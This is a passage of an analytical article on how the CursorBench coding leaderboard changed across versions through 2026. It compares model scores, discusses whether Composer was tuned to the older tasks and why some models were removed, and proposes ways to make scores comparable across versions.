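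Cursor could publish its pass rule and its share of blocked attempts without releasing any tasks. If it offered an API for Composer, testers could run the model in a harness that Cursor didn't build and find out how much of its score it keeps.

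## Comparing the March score with later CursorBench results

Cursor has changed CursorBench four times since it published Composer 2's score of 61.3. The leaderboard now uses different tasks and a longer time limit, and none of the ten models in the March table is still on it.

### Five versions in eight months

| Version | Date (2026) | What Cursor changed | Highest known score |
|---|---|---|---|
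| 3.0 | 11 March | Editing, refactoring and bug-fixing tasks | 63.9 (GPT-5.4) |
| 3.1 | By 18 May | Added codebase understanding, bug finding, planning and code review; improved the grading of some edit tasks | 72.9 (Fable 5 Max) |
| 3.2 | June or July | Added instruction following and advanced tool use | 73.4 (Fable 5.1 Max) |
| 4.0 | Between 12 August and 10 September | Added long jobs, including investigations and following a design | 60.4 (Gemini 4 Carbon High) |
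| 4.1 | Between 16 and 19 November | Altered the instruction-following tasks; gave agents more time | 65.4 (Gemini 4 Neon Extra High) |

Cursor's changelog describes the changes, but most of the dates have to be inferred from other pages. For example, Cursor was still quoting a version 3.2 score for Grok 4.6, which tbreak dates to 12 August. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), an outside record of the leaderboard, lists version 4.0 scores from 10 September.

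When CursorBench 4.0 replaced 3.2, the best score fell from 73.4 to 51.8. Fable 5.1 at maximum effort achieved both scores. Cursor's *Claude Fable 5.1* reports the higher one, and LLMReference's record for 10 September lists the lower one as the best on version 4.0.

### Composer 2 scores 52.2 on version 3.1

Cursor published one later score for Composer 2. *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists it at 52.2 on CursorBench 3.1, which Cursor labels "harder tasks". That is 9.1 points below its March score.

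Composer 2's estimated score on the new tasks depends on what share of version 3.1 they made up. If half the tasks were new and the rest were as easy as before, Composer 2 solved about 43 per cent of the new ones. If only a quarter were new, it solved about 25 per cent. Some old tasks were also graded more strictly or more loosely, which may have changed the overall score.

Composer 2.5's launch score of 63.2 is 1.9 points higher than Composer 2's March score, but the improvement is 11.0 points when both models are tested on CursorBench 3.1.

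Kimi K2.5, Composer 2's base model, is the only other model from the March table with a score on version 3.1. Its score fell from 36.0 to 31.9. Composer 2's lead over it shrank from 25.3 points to 20.3, but most of the gain from Cursor's training carried over to the new mix of tasks. Cursor's June leaderboard includes neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6, so it can't show whether Composer 2 would still have beaten Opus 4.6.

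### Composer 2.5 falls from 63.2 to 27.7

The leaderboard has included Composer 2.5 scores for three versions of CursorBench. The table shows these scores alongside those of some other models tested on more than one version. An empty cell means there is no known score.

| Model | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | | | |
| Composer 2.5 | | 63.2 | 56.1 | 27.7 | |
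| GPT-5.5 High | | 62.6 | 58.4 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | | 63.8 | 62.3 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 High | | | 56.9 | 30.8 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | | | 67.2 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 Max | | | | 57.8 | 58.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 Max | | | | 60.0 | 61.3 |

Most of the drop in Composer 2.5's score from version 3.2 to version 4.0 comes from the change in the test. Sonnet 5 at high effort scored almost the same as Composer 2.5 on version 3.2, and its score also fell on version 4.0, by 26 points.

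Version 4.0 is closer to a new test than to an update. Suppose Cursor kept a fair sample of the old tasks and the new ones make up a share w of the total. Even a model that fails every new task still gets its usual score on the old part, so

w ≥ 1 − (score on 4.0 ÷ score on 3.2).

GPT-5.6 Luna's score at low effort dropped from 37.6 to 16.0. If Cursor kept the easier old tasks, w is at least 57 per cent. If it removed them, w could be smaller.

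Composer's score still fell more than its competitors' scores each time, as one would expect if Cursor had picked or tuned the model to suit the older tasks.

| Change of version | Fall of Cursor's model, in points | Average fall of the other entries, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 3.1 | 9.1 (Composer 2) | 4.1 (Kimi K2.5 only) |
| 3.1 to 3.2 | 7.1 (Composer 2.5) | 2.8 (15 entries) |
| 3.2 to 4.0 | 28.4 (Composer 2.5) | 24.7 (25 entries) |

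The first row is weak evidence, because Kimi K2.5 had fewer points to lose. The second row is stronger evidence, because all 15 other entries that appear on both leaderboards fell by less than Composer 2.5, though they represent only four models at various effort levels. In the third row, one of the 25 entries, GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, fell further.

The older tasks may have suited Composer unusually well, and the new kinds of task may have exposed real weaknesses. Version 4.0 contains longer jobs, but Composer 2.5 averaged only 41 steps on it, up from 33 on version 3.2, while Sonnet 5 at high effort went from 57 to 85. Composer 2.5 may have stopped too early, which could be a side effect of training that penalised long attempts. Separate scores for the old and new tasks would help distinguish these explanations. Whatever the cause, the extra falls of roughly 4 points are larger than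 Composer 2's 3.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 in March.

Composer 2.5 also lost its price advantage. On version 3.1, it was the cheapest model per task and outscored most of the expensive ones. On Cursor's version 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium effort scores 9 points higher at a quarter of the cost.

### A small update can reverse a ranking

Eight models appear on both the early November leaderboard for CursorBench 4.0 and the leaderboard for version 4.1. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort rose only from 57.8 to 58.1, but Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort fell from 39.2 to 34.3, even though version 4.1 looks like a minor revision.

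| Model | Change at its highest effort level, in points | Change at its lowest effort level, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | +3.6 | −2.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | +2.9 | −0.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | +2.3 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | +0.3 | −3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.1 | −4.0 |

All eight models scored lower at their lowest effort level. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would fall once in 256 times, so the new instruction-following tasks are probably harder. More time helps only agents that would otherwise have run out of it, and agents at high effort usually work longest, which would explain why the high-effort scores held up better.

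These shifts are large enough to change how models rank. With both at medium effort, Sonnet 5.5 beat Grok 4.6 by 3.1 points on version 4.0, the same margin by which Composer 2 led Opus 4.6 in March. On version 4.1, Grok leads Sonnet by 4.6 points. Cursor's parent company makes Grok, so the change helped its own model here, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained more at high effort.

The version number also doesn't reflect every change. According to LLMReference, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.2 repeats Cursor's caution that part of the model's score comes from improvements to the prompt and the harness. Fable 5.2 scored 8.2 points more than Fable 5.1 on version 4.0, both at maximum effort, and some of that gain is due to Cursor's software. Cursor's changelog doesn't list any harness changes.

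### The other 61.3

Fable 5.2 at maximum effort scores 61.3 on version 4.1, the same score Composer 2 got in March, although the two models differ greatly in ability.

Composer 2 was never run on version 4.0 or 4.1, but Composer 2.5's results allow a rough estimate of how it would have scored. On version 3.1, Composer 2 solved 83 per cent as many tasks as Composer 2.5. If that ratio held on version 4.0, Composer 2 would have scored about 23, against 60.0 for Fable 5.2. The ratio could easily be different on long tasks, but Composer 2 would have to score more than twice as high as Composer 2.5 to match Fable 5.2.

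Fable 5.2 also did more work for its score than Composer 2 did. It took 295 steps per task on version 4.1 and wrote 541,003 tokens, while Composer 2 took 40 steps on version 3.1 and wrote about 14,000 tokens.

### The leaderboard at the start of December

On 1 December 2026, the version 4.1 leaderboard had 53 entries for 12 models from five companies. These were each company's best results:

| Rank | Entry | Company | Score | Cost per task |
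|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Neon Extra High | Google | 65.4 | $10.67 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 Max | Anthropic | 61.3 | $48.11 |
| 22 | Grok 4.7 Extra High | SpaceX | 48.6 | $10.19 |
| 33 | Muse Spark 1.3 Max | Meta | 41.9 | $2.89 |
| 35 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | OpenAI | 40.9 | $7.60 |

Cursor's leaderboard no longer lists any Composer model. Composer 2 was already gone from version 3.2 in late July, and Composer 2.5 disappeared with the move to version 4.1.

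Ten other models that were on the version 4.0 leaderboard in early November are missing too. Some have direct successors on the new leaderboard, such as Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but others don't. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 50.4 on version 4.0, well above the Muse Spark model that Cursor kept. All the Chinese models are also gone, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 47.7 for $0.98 a task. Cursor's changelog lists changes to tasks and prices but not which models Cursor removed or why. Google documents removals better for Android Bench, its test of AI models on Android programming. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) gives the date Google archived each model, such as 8 July for Claude Opus 4.6.

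### Why GPT-6 is missing

OpenAI's quarrel with SpaceX is the most likely reason that no GPT-6 model appears. When OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would not supply Cursor with new models, it named Astra as its upcoming model. A week later, GitHub (2026) made GPT-6 Astra available in Copilot, a competing coding tool. So Astra was available, though not through Cursor, before the first dated scores from version 4.0.

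Cursor itself hasn't given a reason. It might have been able to test Astra anyway, since Constantin reports that developers could use OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* quotes GDPval ratings of 1,695 for Grok 4.7 and 1,542 for GPT-6 Astra, but uses the older GPT-5.6 Sol for the CursorBench comparison.

The dispute doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna vanished between versions 4.0 and 4.1, because OpenAI had left its existing models in place.

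OpenAI and SpaceX reached their new agreement one day after the date of this leaderboard. Constantin reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, so Cursor can add those models to the leaderboard. Until it does, OpenAI's 35th place reflects the performance of an older model and is little evidence of how the company's current ones perform.

### What Cursor gains by changing the tasks

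New tasks help CursorBench distinguish between the best models. On version 3.2, Opus 5 at maximum effort led Sonnet 5 at maximum effort by 8.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.8. On version 4.0, the same leads were 12.5 and 4.9. Version 4.0 still leaves room for higher scores, but its best score rose from 51.8 on 10 September to 60.4 on 11 November.

Replacing tasks also limits the damage from a leak. The snapshot in the Grok 4.5 leak could have contained the answer to any task except those based on code written later.

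Cursor's customers also now give agents jobs that take hours, and a test made of short edits would be a poor measure of how well a model does them.

Later versions of CursorBench may favour problems that Claude models handle well if Claude Fable 5 helped to write or check the tasks. Anthropic reports that Cursor's team uses Fable to help build more realistic evaluation environments, but neither company has said whether the team used it for CursorBench tasks.

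This makes it hard to follow a model over time. For example, a team that adopted Composer 2 in March can't use the current leaderboard to find out how much better today's models are, because none of the scores there can be compared with the March score.

### How Cursor could connect the versions

The simplest way to make the scores comparable is to run old models on the new test. Cursor evidently reran the eight models it carried over to version 4.1, since their token counts changed along with their scores. Adding Composer 2 would be cheap. If CursorBench had 500 tasks and Cursor ran each five times, at the $0.68 per task that Composer 2.5 cost on version 4.0, the run would cost $1,700, compared with about $120,000 for Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. Other companies' old models become harder to rerun when those companies withdraw them, but Cursor controls Composer and can keep Composer 2 available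 for testing.

Cursor could also keep a fixed set of tasks in every version and publish a separate score for it. Suppose 100 tasks had stayed the same since March, and Composer 2 had solved 60 of them. If a new model solves 80, it is 20 points better on that kind of work, even if the rest of the test has changed. The standard error of the gap is about 5 points, so the comparison would reveal large improvements but miss small ones.

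A permanent set of tasks would eventually leak or become too easy. Cursor could instead carry half the tasks from each version into the next, then compare distant versions through the ones in between. Each step would add error. If each step has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the four steps from version 3.0 to 4.1 have a combined standard error of 3 × √4, or 6 points. Rerunning Composer 2 on the later version would avoid this accumulated error.

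Cursor could also adopt Terminal-Bench's numbering, in which a new first digit means every agent has to run again. CursorBench 4.1 would then have been version 5.0, because regrading an old attempt can't show what the agent would have done with more time.
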